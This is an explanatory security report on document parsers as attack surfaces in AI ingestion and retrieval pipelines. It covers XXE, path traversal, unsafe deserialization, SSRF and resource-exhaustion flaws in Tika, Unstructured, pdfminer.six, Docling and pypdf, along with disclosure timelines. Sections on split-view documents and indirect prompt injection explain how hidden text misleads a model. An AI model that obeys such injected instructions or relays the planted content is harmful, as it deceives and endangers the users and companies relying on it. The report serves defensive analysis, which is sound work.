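# Document parsers as attack surfaces in AI pipelines: PDF ingestion, retrieval sources and sandboxed rendering

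## How does a document become text that a language model reads?

Document ingestion turns files such as PDFs, Word documents and emails into text or images that a language model can take as input. Chat assistants do this whenever a user uploads a file. Companies also do it in bulk for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers a question by first fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to the model. An ingestion pipeline is the chain of programs that takes in a file, extracts its content and passes it to a model or an index. Its central components are parsers, which read files in a particular format and recover their structure. Parsers handle files that strangers wrote, often before any person has looked at them.

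Several programs may process the same page. An extractor is a parser that produces the text the model gets. A loader is a framework component that wraps an extractor. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, offers many loaders. A renderer draws the page as a person sees it, and a reader is the application a person uses to open the document, such as Adobe Acrobat Reader. Different teams wrote these programs, and their results sometimes differ.

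### What is inside a PDF, an Office file and an email

A PDF file is organized somewhat like a small database. It holds numbered objects (numbers, strings, lists, dictionaries, and streams of data, which are usually compressed), and a table near the end gives the byte position of each. Every page has one or more content streams, which are sequences of drawing commands that use codes to place characters at coordinates. A font object links each code to the shape that appears on the page, and a separate, optional table links the code to a letter for searching and copying, so drawing and text extraction look up the codes in different places. A PDF can also nest its compression filters so that 5 kilobytes expand to a petabyte in memory, unless the parser enforces a limit.

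PDFs can also hold forms, in two incompatible designs. AcroForms are part of the PDF standard. XFA (XML Forms Architecture) is a proprietary Adobe design that embeds a form written in XML, a text format for structured data, in the PDF. The Library of Congress's *PDF 2.0, ISO 32000-2 (2017, 2020)* lists XFA among the features that version 2.0 of the standard dropped or deprecated. Old files with XFA forms remain, and some parsers still open them, including Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many formats. Apache Tika's *Security* lists a past flaw that allowed XML external entity (XXE) injection through XFA in versions 1.13 to 3.2.1. In an XXE injection, the XML makes its parser fetch a local file or a network address.

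A PDF can also contain active content. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a study of PDF-based attacks, describes keywords that make a PDF run JavaScript, act automatically when someone opens or closes it, or open an embedded file. A PDF can carry whole files as attachments, and PDF 2.0 lets an author associate each one with a particular page.

A modern Office file (.docx, .xlsx or .pptx) is a ZIP archive of XML parts. Some parts hold the main text, sheets or slides; others hold headers, comments, speaker notes, styles and metadata, and relationship files link them. The specification is more than 5,000 pages long, according to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026). To extract the text, a program must unzip the archive, parse the XML and decide what counts as content.

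An email's body and attachments are separate blocks, called MIME parts, each with its own character encoding. One message can contain several contradictory encodings, according to a change note for the extraction library Unstructured that SemanticDiff reproduces. Files can also be nested, and each layer needs another parser. A forwarded invoice, for example, may be a PDF inside an email inside another email, and the PDF may itself have a spreadsheet attached.

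### One invoice, from inbox to prompt

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice to a company whose staff can ask an AI assistant about suppliers. Every program that handles the invoice runs under an account on some machine. An attacker who takes over one of these programs can read, write or contact anything its account can.

A mail server accepts the message, and a connector copies it into the pipeline. The connector needs credentials for the mailbox and often for many other systems. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, describes a commercial platform from the company behind Unstructured that pulls documents from Amazon's S3 storage, Google Drive, OneDrive and Salesforce and delivers the output to a destination the customer chooses. Such a platform needs access to both the sources and the destination. The connector interprets little of the invoice, so the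 danger at this stage comes mostly from what its machine can access.

Next, software has to identify the file's format. Unstructured's *Partitioning* explains that the library uses libmagic, which recognises formats from their bytes, and falls back on the file extension if libmagic is missing. Apache Tika's *Content Detection* describes checking the opening bytes first, then the file name, then the declared content type. The sender can control all of these. Detection normally runs inside the pipeline's own process, with that process's permissions, and the result determines which parser is used. Unstructured passes old .doc files to LibreOffice, a full office suite, and .epub, .odt and .rtf files to the converter pandoc. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose which installed parser opens it, and can target the weakest.

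Detection also fails on some harmless files. In April 2019, Library of Congress staff tried six sample PDFs from the PDF Association, the format's industry body. Adobe's Acrobat tools failed to recognise one of them as a valid PDF because its PDF content begins partway into the file.

Next, the pipeline can extract the attachment from the message. LangChain's email loader, which wraps Unstructured, processes attachments only if the developer turns that option on. Unstructured then writes the attachment to a temporary folder, which requires permission to write to disk, and runs type detection again on the saved file. Attias found that the library built the temporary path from the attachment's original name, which the sender chooses. This flaw allowed path traversal, in which a file name or path causes a program to read or write outside its intended folder. Version 0.18.18 of Unstructured fixed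 it.

Parsing exposes more code to malicious input than any other step. If a PDF has extractable text, the tool Unstructured by default extracts it with pdfminer, a Python library. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) call such libraries rule-based extractors and point out that tools built specifically for language models, such as LlamaParse, often wrap one of them in extra preprocessing. A company can also send the file to a hosted service, which exposes the vendor's parser to the risk instead of the company's.

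The damage a compromised parser can do depends on where it runs. When a program calls an Apache Tika parser directly, the parser runs on the program's own thread and in its memory, according to Tika's *Security* documentation. An attacker who takes over the parser can then reach everything the program can, including any database passwords and access keys in memory. Tika's developers strongly advise against running Tika in the same Java process as an indexer or search system. In *Release 4.0.0* (18 August 2026), they moved parsing into separate worker processes where possible. A separate process contains a crash, but it does not by itself remove access to files or the network. A sandbox restricts that access by limiting the files, network and system functions a program can reach.

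A scanned invoice has no text to extract, so the pipeline draws each page as an image and passes it to optical character recognition (OCR) software such as Tesseract, which recovers letters from pictures, or to a vision-language model, which takes images as input. Some pipelines do this for every document. Drawing a page still requires parsing the PDF. Tika 4.0.0 draws pages with PDFBox or Poppler, and either one reads the same untrusted bytes as a text extractor, with whatever rights its process holds. Text extraction remains the dominant approach, in large part because it is cheaper. Li estimates that it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision-language model read it.

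After extraction, the invoice is plain text. Software cuts it into chunks, often about a paragraph long, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A vector database stores the results. These programs never process the PDF's fonts or compressed streams, so a malformed font cannot compromise them, and the main permission they need is to write to that database. But the text they process still comes from the sender. Apache Tika's *Security Model* describes Tika's output as "an extraction, not a sanitized rendering". Links of any kind, spreadsheet formulas and control characters can pass through.

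When an employee asks what the company owes the supplier, the system embeds the question, finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt with the question and the developer's instructions. Retrieval needs read access to the index. The model then processes the supplier's text with whatever permissions the application has given it, which may be limited to answering or may include sending email or approving a payment.

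### Exploiting the machine or misleading the model

An attacker can use a malicious invoice to exploit the machine that parses it. The worst outcome is remote code execution, in which the attacker runs code of their choice on that machine. Path traversal can lead to this if it lets the attacker write any file, because they can often overwrite one that the system later runs. Memory corruption, in which input overwrites memory it should not change, can also lead to remote code execution. So can unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data in a way that can run code. Less serious outcomes include a crash or a stolen file. Apache Tika's developers tell operators to assume that a hostile file "may crash, hang, or take over the parsing process", because Tika relies on many outside libraries, any of which may contain undiscovered flaws.

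All of this requires a weakness in some program, which developers can fix, but the weakness is not always an implementation bug. It can also be a design decision to support a dangerous feature in untrusted files. *Processing Dangerous Paths*, a 2021 analysis, tested 28 popular PDF applications using only legitimate features of the PDF standard and found 26 vulnerable to at least one attack. The attacks ranged from denial of service to code execution. A program that ignores the dangerous feature does not have this weakness.

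A valid invoice can also mislead the model. A split-view document is a valid file whose extracted text differs in meaning from its visible page, so the accountant sees one amount due and the model receives another. Liu and Ming use the term "extraction gap" for each reproducible way in which extracted text departs from the rendered page, and they confirmed 25 of them in PDFs. No program has to malfunction, because the PDF standard lets renderers and extractors draw on different parts of the file and does not require their outputs to match. Li describes similar attacks on Office files that use only standard features and leave the document opening normally. Fixing a parser's bugs therefore does not remove the problem, and a malware scanner has no malicious code to find.

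Indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in outside content that a model reads and may follow, also works through the text. An attacker can hide the instructions in an extraction gap or print them in plain view. An injected instruction does nothing if the model refuses to follow it, but a false total works without the model disobeying the user, because a model that reports the document faithfully, as the user asked, will report the wrong number.

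### The missing click, and what a severity score leaves out

Many document attacks depend on a person. JavaScript-based attacks were the most common kind in PDFs at the time of *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, and these scripts typically run only when someone opens the file in a reader that will execute them. Much workplace security advice is therefore to avoid opening strange attachments, but an automatic pipeline opens them routinely.

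The clearest demonstration so far that automatic decoding exposes software to attack comes from phones. Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that Google Messages now decodes incoming audio attachments automatically so that it can transcribe them. This exposed audio decoders on most Android phones to zero-click attacks, which need no action from the victim. The team built a working zero-click exploit chain against the Pixel 9 to show that the danger was practical, and warned that AI features could greatly enlarge this kind of exposure. Audio on a phone is only an analogy for PDFs on a server, but in both cases the software has to decode the file before anyone asks to see it. However, a script written for Acrobat does nothing in an extractor without a JavaScript engine, so the attacker has to find a flaw in the extractor itself.

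Pipelines can open files without a user's click, which also affects how to read security notices. A CVE is the public identifier of a known flaw; the path traversal in Unstructured is CVE-2025-64712. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists, and it may not have a CVE yet. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, and the Unstructured flaw scored 9.8. The score vendors usually publish combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access and user help it requires, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not measure how likely an attack is, or whether a particular installation ever runs the flawed code. For example, a pipeline that does not open email attachments never reaches the vulnerable step in Unstructured. A flaw in a PDF reader scores lower when a person must open the file, so that score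 is too low for a pipeline that runs a library with the same flaw on every incoming attachment.

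## How can a file read, write or run things on the server that parses it?

In ordinary use, a document parser opens other files, fetches web addresses, rebuilds saved objects and reserves memory. In many formats, the document specifies which file or address to use and how much memory to reserve. A parser that follows these directions without checking them lets whoever wrote the document act with the parser's permissions. Since 2025, researchers have reported flaws of this kind in Tika, a Java program, and in the Python libraries Docling, pdfminer.six and pypdf. None of these flaws requires memory corruption, which mainly affects parsers written in C or C++, including those in many PDF readers.

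### An XML form that opens other files

XML lets a document define entities, which are named placeholders that the parser replaces with text. A contract could define the customer's name once and use the placeholder throughout. An external entity takes its replacement text from a file or a network address. A parser that supports external entities opens that file or address with its own permissions and inserts whatever it finds. XML external entity (XXE) injection works because the attacker writes the XML and so chooses what the parser opens.

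In Tika, the way in was an XFA form, the old Adobe design that embeds XML in a PDF. An attack on this flaw, CVE-2025-66516, has four steps:

1. The attacker puts an XFA form in a PDF and defines an external entity in the form's XML.
2. Tika's PDF parser finds the form and hands its XML to a component that extracts form text.
3. This component gets an XML reader from tika-core, the library that all of Tika's parsers share.
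4. The reader opens the file or address that the entity names, and the contents can end up in the extracted text.

sassoftware's *CVE-2025-66516 & CVE-2025-54988 Analysis and Mitigation*, which documents a patched copy of Tika from the analytics company SAS, traces this path through the code. An attacker could use it to read sensitive data or to trigger requests to internal systems and outside servers, as Allison (2025) wrote in *CVE-2025-54988*, the Tika project's first notice of the flaw. Security researchers call the second effect server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is useful to attackers because a company's server can often reach internal services that the public internet cannot. The attacker does not always need to see the extracted text, either. Stolen data can also leave in an error message or over a separate network connection, according to sassoftware.

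Tika's developers had tried to prevent this with an XML reader handler that was supposed to neutralize external entities by returning a harmless string. As Apache Tika's maintainers explained after the first notice, Java's built-in reader silently ignored the string, while an alternative reader, Woodstox, accepted it. The same Tika version could therefore be vulnerable in one installation and not in another, depending on which XML library was present.

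Version 3.2.2 fixed the flaw by turning off the part of XML where a document defines entities. The maintainers recommend 3.2.3, which also fixes a bug affecting people who use Woodstox or run Tika as a server. They stopped supporting the older 2.x series in April 2025 and do not plan another release of it. Users of 2.x can add Woodstox, build Tika from corrected 2.x source code, or turn off form extraction, which takes two settings because one can override the other. Blocking PDFs instead leaves the faulty reader in tika-core, where a company's own parsers may still call it.

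Böck (2025), in *Re: CVE-2025-54988*, argued that Java is primarily at fault. Java's XML libraries accept external entities unless a developer turns them off, whereas most others now disable them by default. Böck, an independent security researcher, thinks it absurd to expect every program that parses XML to take extra precautions. Tika's history supports this view. The project had already fixed CVE-2016-4434, an XXE flaw involving spreadsheets and PDF metadata, in version 1.13, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Apache Tika does not properly initialize the XML parser or choose handlers*. That version was also the first with the XFA flaw. The team knew about the problem and had written a safeguard, but still shipped a vulnerable parser for years because Java gave no warning that the safeguard had no effect.

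### One flaw, two CVEs and several scores

Apache first announced the flaw on 20 August 2025 as CVE-2025-54988 and named only the PDF parser module as affected. Tika comes as a set of packages, and a Java project can use a different version of each. The malicious form entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code and the fix were both in tika-core, so anyone who upgraded only the PDF module stayed vulnerable.

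On 4 December Apache issued the second identifier, CVE-2025-66516, to correct the list of affected packages (Openwall, 2025). The correction adds tika-core. It also adds that the PDF parser in Tika 1.x was in a package called tika-parsers, so a search for the package named in August would have missed those versions.

Some databases still gave poor upgrade advice after that. CVE Feed's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) recommends updating tika-parsers to 1.28.5 or later, but 1.28.5 is itself listed as affected. GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-F58C-GQ56-VJJF* (2025) reproduces, lists 2.0.0 as the fixed version of tika-parsers, but by that version the PDF parser had moved to its own module, which remained vulnerable until 3.2.2. The safest check is whether tika-core is at 3.2.2 or later.

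The severity scores also differ, although both CVEs describe the same flaw. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, includes scores from Apache and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in *CVE-2025-54988* (2025). CVE Feed records how the second CVE's scores changed and includes a score from NIST, the US standards agency. The software company Red Hat published its own scores in *CVE-2025-54988* and *CVE-2025-66516* (2025).

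| Scored by | CVE | CVSS version | Score | Assumed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | CVE-2025-54988 | 3.1 | 8.4 | Local |
| CISA | CVE-2025-54988 | 3.1 | 9.8 | Network |
| Red Hat | CVE-2025-54988 | 3.1 | 9.4 | Network |
| Apache, 4 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66516 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Network |
| NIST, 18 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66516 | 3.1 | 9.8 | Network |
| Apache, 30 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66516 | 3.1 | 8.4 | Local |
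| Red Hat | CVE-2025-66516 | 3.1 | 10.0 | Network |

Apache's score of 8.4 differs from NIST's 9.8 only because Apache lists the route of attack as "local" and NIST lists it as "network". "Local" suits a program that opens files already on the machine. "Network" better describes a pipeline that accepts uploads or email, so its operators should use the higher score. Serious damage to data also counts toward all seven scores, although Apache's notices mention only reading data and sending requests. SecurityWeek lists remote code execution as a possible result of XXE flaws in general, but Apache does not claim it for this one.

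Censys' *December 8 Advisory* (2025) found no known exploitation of the flaw and counted 565 potentially vulnerable Tika servers on the internet. That count could be too low because it leaves out copies of Tika inside other applications, which Censys cannot detect. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) links to reports that Atlassian and Adobe had to patch products because of the flaw. The count could also be too high because Tika's server edition comes with Woodstox, so some of the servers may have been safe.

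In January 2026 CISA rated exploitation of the flaw as "poc" (proof of concept) in MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), meaning that a public demonstration exists but CISA knows of no attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) shows that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and gives an estimated 1.6% chance of exploitation within 30 days. CVE Feed lists ten public code repositories as exploits, but at least one is an ordinary connector for Amazon's Bedrock AI service that dates from June 2024. Still, an XXE attack can copy a file without crashing or changing anything, so some victims might never notice.

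### Saved objects that run code

Programs often save an object from memory to a file (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). Some formats store only plain values, such as text, numbers and lists, and are fairly safe to load. Others let the file specify a function to call while the program rebuilds the object. If the program accepts any function, whoever wrote the file can run code. Python's own format, pickle, works this way. YAML, a text format for structured data, carries the same risk if the program reads it with a loader that can build arbitrary Python objects.

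Docling is an open-source framework that converts documents into data for AI models. In *Docling RCE*, Lumelsky (2026) described CVE-2026-24009, a flaw that researchers at Oligo Security had found in Docling. According to Lumelsky, an attacker could run code on the server during normal parsing "simply by supplying a malicious document".

The official advisory is much narrower. OSV's *GHSA-vqxf-v2gg-x3hc* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, places the flaw in docling-core, the library that defines Docling's data types. An attack works only if two conditions both hold:

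- The application uses a version of PyYAML, a popular YAML library, older than 5.4.
- The application calls a particular function, `load_from_yaml`, on YAML from an untrusted source.

Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting docling-core package* (2026) gives the same two conditions, neither of which Lumelsky mentions. They rule out most of Lumelsky's scenario. The function loads a document Docling has already converted and saved as YAML, so a PDF invoice from a stranger would not normally reach it. The attacker would need an application that accepts saved Docling documents from outside or loads them from a folder other people can write to. The underlying PyYAML flaw has a CVE number from 2020, so the application would also have to be using a very old version of that library.

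Lumelsky is right that developers can inherit a dangerous loader from a library they never chose directly. But the advisory contradicts the post's claim that any malicious document is enough. The post also promotes Oligo's product for blocking such attacks, which is another reason to rely on the advisory for the conditions an attack requires.

Version 2.48.4 of docling-core fixed the flaw by switching to PyYAML's safe loader. People who cannot upgrade docling-core can update PyYAML instead. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1, with high attack complexity. MITRE's *Docling Core vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via unsafe PyYAML usage* (2026) includes a CISA rating of "none" for exploitation, but CISA made it less than an hour after the entry appeared, so it is weak evidence about what happened later. Lumelsky, who wrote three weeks later, cites attacks on other deserialization flaws but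 none on this one.

An ordinary PDF can trigger CVE-2025-64512, a flaw in pdfminer.six. This library is a community-maintained version of PDFMiner, the extractor that Unstructured uses by default. It needs character maps, tables that link the codes in a PDF to characters, to read Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts. The library stores these maps as compressed pickle files in its own folder. A font in the PDF specifies the map it needs by name, and pdfminer.six turns that name into a file path.

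Before version 20251107, the library hardly checked the name. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1762* (2026) explains that a malicious PDF could give a full path elsewhere on the disk. The library would then load a pickle file from there and run any code in it. The attack combines path traversal with unsafe deserialization.

The PDF only points to the code, however, so the attacker also needs a malicious pickle file where pdfminer.six can open it. On Linux and macOS, the file must already be on the machine or a connected drive, and the attacker must know its exact location when writing the PDF. According to the advisory, this is difficult or impossible in many cases. On Windows, a file path can be a network location, so the attacker can host the pickle file on another machine.

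Some ingestion pipelines make the attack easier on Linux too. The advisory gives the example of a shared network folder for incoming PDFs at a known location. If outsiders can put any type of file there, an attacker can supply both the PDF and the pickle file. An attacker could also place the pickle file through a separate file-write flaw, such as the path traversal in Unstructured.

The first fix limited where a PDF could direct the library, but it was incomplete because pdfminer.six still loaded pickle files from its character map folders. An administrator can add folders to that search path, and if an attacker can write to one of them, the library will still run the attacker's code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1761* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user with few rights gained full control of a Linux system this way, because the search path included a shared upload folder. According to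 the advisory, a proper fix has to stop using pickle for character maps. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also attributes the flaw to the incomplete patch. Version 20251230 fixed this second flaw, so operators who stopped at the November release need to upgrade again.

The first flaw scores 8.6 and the second 7.8. The first score is based on an attack that needs a person's help, so it is too low for an automatic pipeline. CISA rated exploitation of the first flaw as "poc" (proof of concept) two days after publication, according to MITRE's *pdfminer.six vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted PDF Input* (2025). Both advisories contain working demonstrations, but neither reports a real attack.

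### Files and addresses that a document can request

Many formats let a document include material from elsewhere. A web page loads images from other addresses, and a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and physics, can pull in chapters and figures from separate files. A converter has to follow some of these references to produce a complete result, but it also has to make sure they stay within the document's own folder.

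From version 2.73.0 until 2.91.0, Docling's LaTeX converter did not check whether the files a document requested were inside that document's folder. OSV's *GHSA-2j5p-7p5m-cvqr* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-44022. A LaTeX document could make Docling read any file that its process had permission to open, and the contents could then appear in the converted document. The fix works out the full path of each requested file and blocks any path outside the document's folder.

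The consequences can be worse in a retrieval system than in a simple file converter. Suppose an attacker uploads a LaTeX paper with a command to include the server's configuration file. Docling inserts the file's text into the paper, and the next program in the pipeline splits the result into chunks and indexes it. The company's document collection now contains the configuration text, perhaps including a database password. If the attacker can query the assistant, they may be able to retrieve the password by asking about database settings. Even if the attacker can't, the assistant may reveal it to employees who shouldn't have it.

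The same can happen with the Tika flaw when the contents of a file enter the extracted text. Upgrading the parser does not remove text already in the index, so after such an attack an operator also has to delete the affected chunks and replace any exposed passwords.

Docling's HTML converter had a wider set of problems, tracked as CVE-2026-47214. OSV's *GHSA-q29v-xc37-wh5m* (2026) describes two options that let the converter fetch resources a page refers to, one for local files and one for network addresses. When enabled, the first let a page request files outside the intended folder, and the second let it make Docling contact internal systems, another case of server-side request forgery. Docling also did not check redirects, so a server at a harmless-looking address could send it on to an address it should not visit. The converter had no size limits for downloaded or embedded images either.

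The developers fixed some of this in version 2.91.0 and the rest in 2.94.0. Docling now rejects absolute file paths and checks that relative ones stay in the permitted folder. It also checks network addresses and redirects, and limits download times and sizes. Operators who upgraded to 2.91.0 for the LaTeX flaw still need 2.94.0 for the complete HTML fix.

The severity scores for these two flaws could lead an operator to fix them in the wrong order. The HTML flaw scores 7.1 and the LaTeX flaw 5.5. But both fetching options in the HTML converter are off by default, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47214* (2026) confirms that users who have not changed them need no workaround. The LaTeX advisory mentions no such setting and recommends avoiding untrusted LaTeX files or processing them in a sandbox. The LaTeX flaw affects only pipelines that accept LaTeX, but with Docling's default settings, those pipelines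 are more exposed to it than to the HTML flaw.

These flaws also affect companies that never installed Docling themselves. Red Hat lists a retrieval component of OpenShift AI, its platform for building AI applications, as affected by the HTML flaw. Red Hat also warns, in *CVE-2026-44022*, that the LaTeX flaw could expose passwords and configuration files on the same platform.

Neither Docling flaw has a documented attack. MITRE's *Docling* (2026) shows that CISA rated exploitation of the LaTeX flaw as "none" the day after publication. MITRE's *Docling: Unsafe URI and Path Handling in HTML Backend* (2026) shows the same rating for the HTML flaw, made about two hours after publication. Both ratings came too early to show much. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44022* (2026) reports that the LaTeX flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and puts the chance that exploitation will be observed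 within 30 days below 1%.

### Small files that use up time and memory

An attacker can also stop a pipeline without stealing anything or running code. In a resource exhaustion attack, a file makes the parser use so much time or memory that it hangs or crashes. The file can be small, because many formats let a few bytes represent a large amount of data or work.

The best-known example is a decompression bomb, such as a PDF that nests compression filters so that it expands enormously. XML entities can expand in a similar way. In the "billion laughs" attack, one entity stands for ten copies of a second, which stands for ten copies of a third, and so on. After nine levels, the first entity has become a billion copies of the original text. The fix for Tika's XXE flaw also prevents this attack, because it stops documents from defining any entities.

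A loop of references can use up memory with even less data. A PDF can store a piece of page content, such as a logo, as a form XObject (unrelated to fillable forms), which pages and other form XObjects can reuse. In pypdf, a Python library for reading PDFs, a form XObject that referred to itself could use up large amounts of memory during text extraction. Corgea's *pypdf* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-49461, which version 6.12.2 fixed. A parser can avoid the problem by tracking which objects it is already processing.

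Deep nesting can cause problems even when nothing in the file refers to itself. Parsers often handle a list inside a list by calling the same routine again for the inner list. Each call uses memory until it finishes, so thousands of levels can crash a parser that has no depth limit.

Attackers can also exploit a parser's tolerance of damaged files, which is useful because many harmless PDFs contain errors. When a compressed stream was malformed, pypdf fell back on decompressing it one byte at a time, which could be very slow. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27026* (2026) describes this flaw, which version 6.7.1 fixed. In another case, a PDF left out the entry that points to the start of the document's structure and declared a very large number of objects. Corgea reports that this caused long processing times only in pypdf's tolerant mode. Strict mode avoided the problem, but it may also reject harmless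 files that are damaged. Version 6.6.0 fixed the flaw in tolerant mode.

A false size declaration works because parsers often use a number in the file to decide how much work to do. OSV's *CVE-2026-41168* (2026) describes a similar flaw elsewhere in pypdf, where the file overstated the size of its internal tables. In TuxCare's *CVE-2026-27025* (2026), the excessive values were in the table that links a font's codes to letters, so such a PDF could look normal in a PDF viewer and still stall a text extractor.

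The published severity scores for these pypdf flaws are moderate. OSV's *GHSA-763m-79hh-57f2* (2026), a September advisory about pages with very many form XObjects, gives 4.8, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3610* (2026), an August advisory about malformed object tables, gives 6.9. The advisories describe what an attacker could do but mention no actual attacks. Corrupt files can also cause failures by accident. Apache Tika's list of past problems includes an endless loop caused by a corrupt MP3 file and a memory failure caused by a corrupt PDF.

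The damage to a pipeline depends on how it handles failures. If one program processes every document in turn, a single bad file can hold up all the rest. Automatic retries can make this worse, because restarting a crashed parser on the same file will crash it again. Upgrading pypdf fixes only known cases. Limits on processing time, memory and decompressed size also protect against unknown ones, as long as the pipeline sets the failed file aside.

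## Why are pipelines that read email exposed before anyone opens a message?

Anyone who knows an email address can send a file to it. If a pipeline indexes that mailbox, the file reaches the company's parsers whether or not the recipient opens the message. Other software may process it too, such as a scanner that checks attachments for malware or an AI assistant that searches the mailbox to answer an employee's question. Researchers have found serious flaws in all of these systems, and spies have exploited such flaws in a scanner.

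### An attachment name that decides where the file goes

CVE-2025-64712, the path traversal in Unstructured, is in the code that reads .msg files, the format in which Microsoft Outlook stores individual emails. A .msg file contains the message, its attachments and the attachments' names. Attias traced what the library did with each attachment:

1. It took the attachment's original name from the .msg file.
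2. It joined that name to the path of a temporary folder.
3. It wrote the attachment's contents to the resulting path.
4. It worked out the type of the saved file and extracted the text.

The second step is safe only if the attachment's name doesn't contain a path. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a name with enough of them can lead out of the temporary folder and into any other folder on the machine. The attacker also chooses the attachment's contents, so they can put any file they like anywhere the process has permission to write. The library saves the file before it checks the type, so the attachment doesn't have to be a document.

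Servers run or trust some files automatically, so an attacker may only need to write to them. Linux, for example, keeps a schedule of commands to run at set times, and an attacker can add a command and wait for it to run. Another file lists the cryptographic keys that can log in to an account remotely, so an attacker who adds their own key can log in. OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, also mentions overwriting Python packages. The pipeline would then run the attacker's code the next time it loaded the altered package.

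Attias writes that this kind of flaw "almost always leads to code execution". That is plausible if the pipeline runs with administrator rights, but less certain if it runs under an ordinary account, cannot change its own program files, and is on a machine with no scheduler or remote login. The advisory lists code execution only as a potential result.

The attack also requires the application to have attachment processing turned on. The summary of Attias's report omits this condition, and so does the CVE record, which OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) reproduces. The condition is easy to meet because invoices and contracts usually arrive as attachments. Unlike LangChain's email loader, some products process attachments unless the customer opts out. Hyperscience's *Processing EML files' attachments* describes this as the default in recent versions of its document-processing software. The CVE does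 not cover that software.

The advisory may be too narrow in another way, because it mentions only .msg files. The public note accompanying Unstructured's fix describes a flaw in how the library handled attachment names in both .msg files and ordinary emails, and the developers corrected both. The new code removes any folders from the attachment's name and uses "unknown" if the name is invalid or dangerous. An operator who never handles .msg files could read the advisory and wrongly conclude that they don't need to upgrade.

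### Eighty-eight days between the fix and the warning

Attias reported the flaw on 29 October 2025, and Unstructured's developers released a fixed version on 7 November. By 1 December they had also fixed their hosted service. They published the advisory on 3 February 2026, 88 days after releasing the fix, and the CVE record followed a day later. Until then, users could download the fixed version but had no advisory explaining why they should. Companies that check their software against lists of known flaws would not have found this one.

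The company told Attias in December that it was waiting for large customers who run its software on their own machines to finish upgrading. This was a reasonable concern, because an advisory helps attackers as well as users, and a large company can take weeks to test and install an update. On 1 February, Attias told the company of plans to publish a week later, partly because users outside those large companies were still at risk. The company published its advisory two days after that.

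The case for delaying the warning is weaker because the fix was public. The note published with it identified the flaw as a path traversal and listed the types of malicious file name that the developers had tested. An attacker who followed changes to the library could have worked out the attack in November, while most users had little reason to read the note. The delay probably did reduce attention from less careful attackers, since a public flaw with a score of 9.8 attracts more interest than one code change among many, but that justifies a delay of a few weeks better than one of three months. Google's Project Zero's policy is to allow 30 days for people to install a fix before it publishes the details. On that schedule, Unstructured's users would have been warned in early December.

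None of these sources reports an attack that used the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) includes a CISA rating of "none" for exploitation, but CISA assigned that rating less than two hours after the record appeared. CISA also rated the attack as automatable, meaning an attacker could carry it out against many targets with little manual work.

The available figures don't show how many companies were exposed. Attias writes that 87% of Fortune 1000 companies use Unstructured, but gives no source. Even if that is right, a company was exposed only if it used an old version to process email attachments from outsiders, and the figure doesn't measure how many did. Attias also reports more than 4 million downloads a month, but one company can download a library many times, for example whenever it rebuilds its software. About 100,000 files on GitHub use LangChain's community loaders, but some of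 them never call Unstructured, because LangChain has loaders for many other tools and formats.

### Spies attacked a mail scanner

The best evidence that attackers exploit automatic attachment parsing comes from Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, an appliance that companies use to screen incoming mail. Its virus scanner, Amavis, used the open-source library Spreadsheet::ParseExcel to parse Excel attachments.

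An Excel file contains number formats, short pieces of text that control how numbers appear, such as how many decimal places to show. The library passed this text to a function that runs it as code in Perl, the language the library is written in. *CVE-2023-7101* (2023), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the flaw. An attacker could put Perl code in a spreadsheet's number format and email the file to a company with a Barracuda gateway, whose scanner would run the code while checking whether the attachment was safe.

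In December 2023, Barracuda disclosed that attackers had done this. Barracuda and the security firm Mandiant attributed the attacks to UNC4841, a group they link to China. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023) describes two backdoors the attackers installed, disguised as parts of Barracuda's own software. One, SALTWATER, let them copy files to and from the gateway, run commands, and send their own traffic through it. The other, SEASPY, monitored email traffic and waited for a special network message to activate it.

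Barracuda said the attacks affected only a "small number" of customers, according to CRN's *Barracuda Says ‘Small Number’ Of ESG Customers Impacted In New Attacks*. Those customers had bought the email gateway to protect themselves from malicious attachments, but the attackers got in through the program that inspected those attachments.

The library's developers could have fixed the flaw much earlier. According to CPANSec (2024), the security group for Perl's main software archive, the researcher Đình Hải Lê found the flaw in October 2022 and tried to contact the library's last maintainer in November, without success. Lê published a working demonstration in March 2023. The library still had no fix in late December, when CISA emailed its former maintainers and the message reached CPANSec. The group found a former maintainer who still had the right to release a new version, and the fix came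 out within a day.

Attackers therefore had access to a public demonstration for nine months before the library was fixed. CPANSec could not establish when the Barracuda attacks took place, so it is unclear whether the attackers used Lê's demonstration or found the flaw themselves. Users of Unstructured, by contrast, had a fix three months before the advisory.

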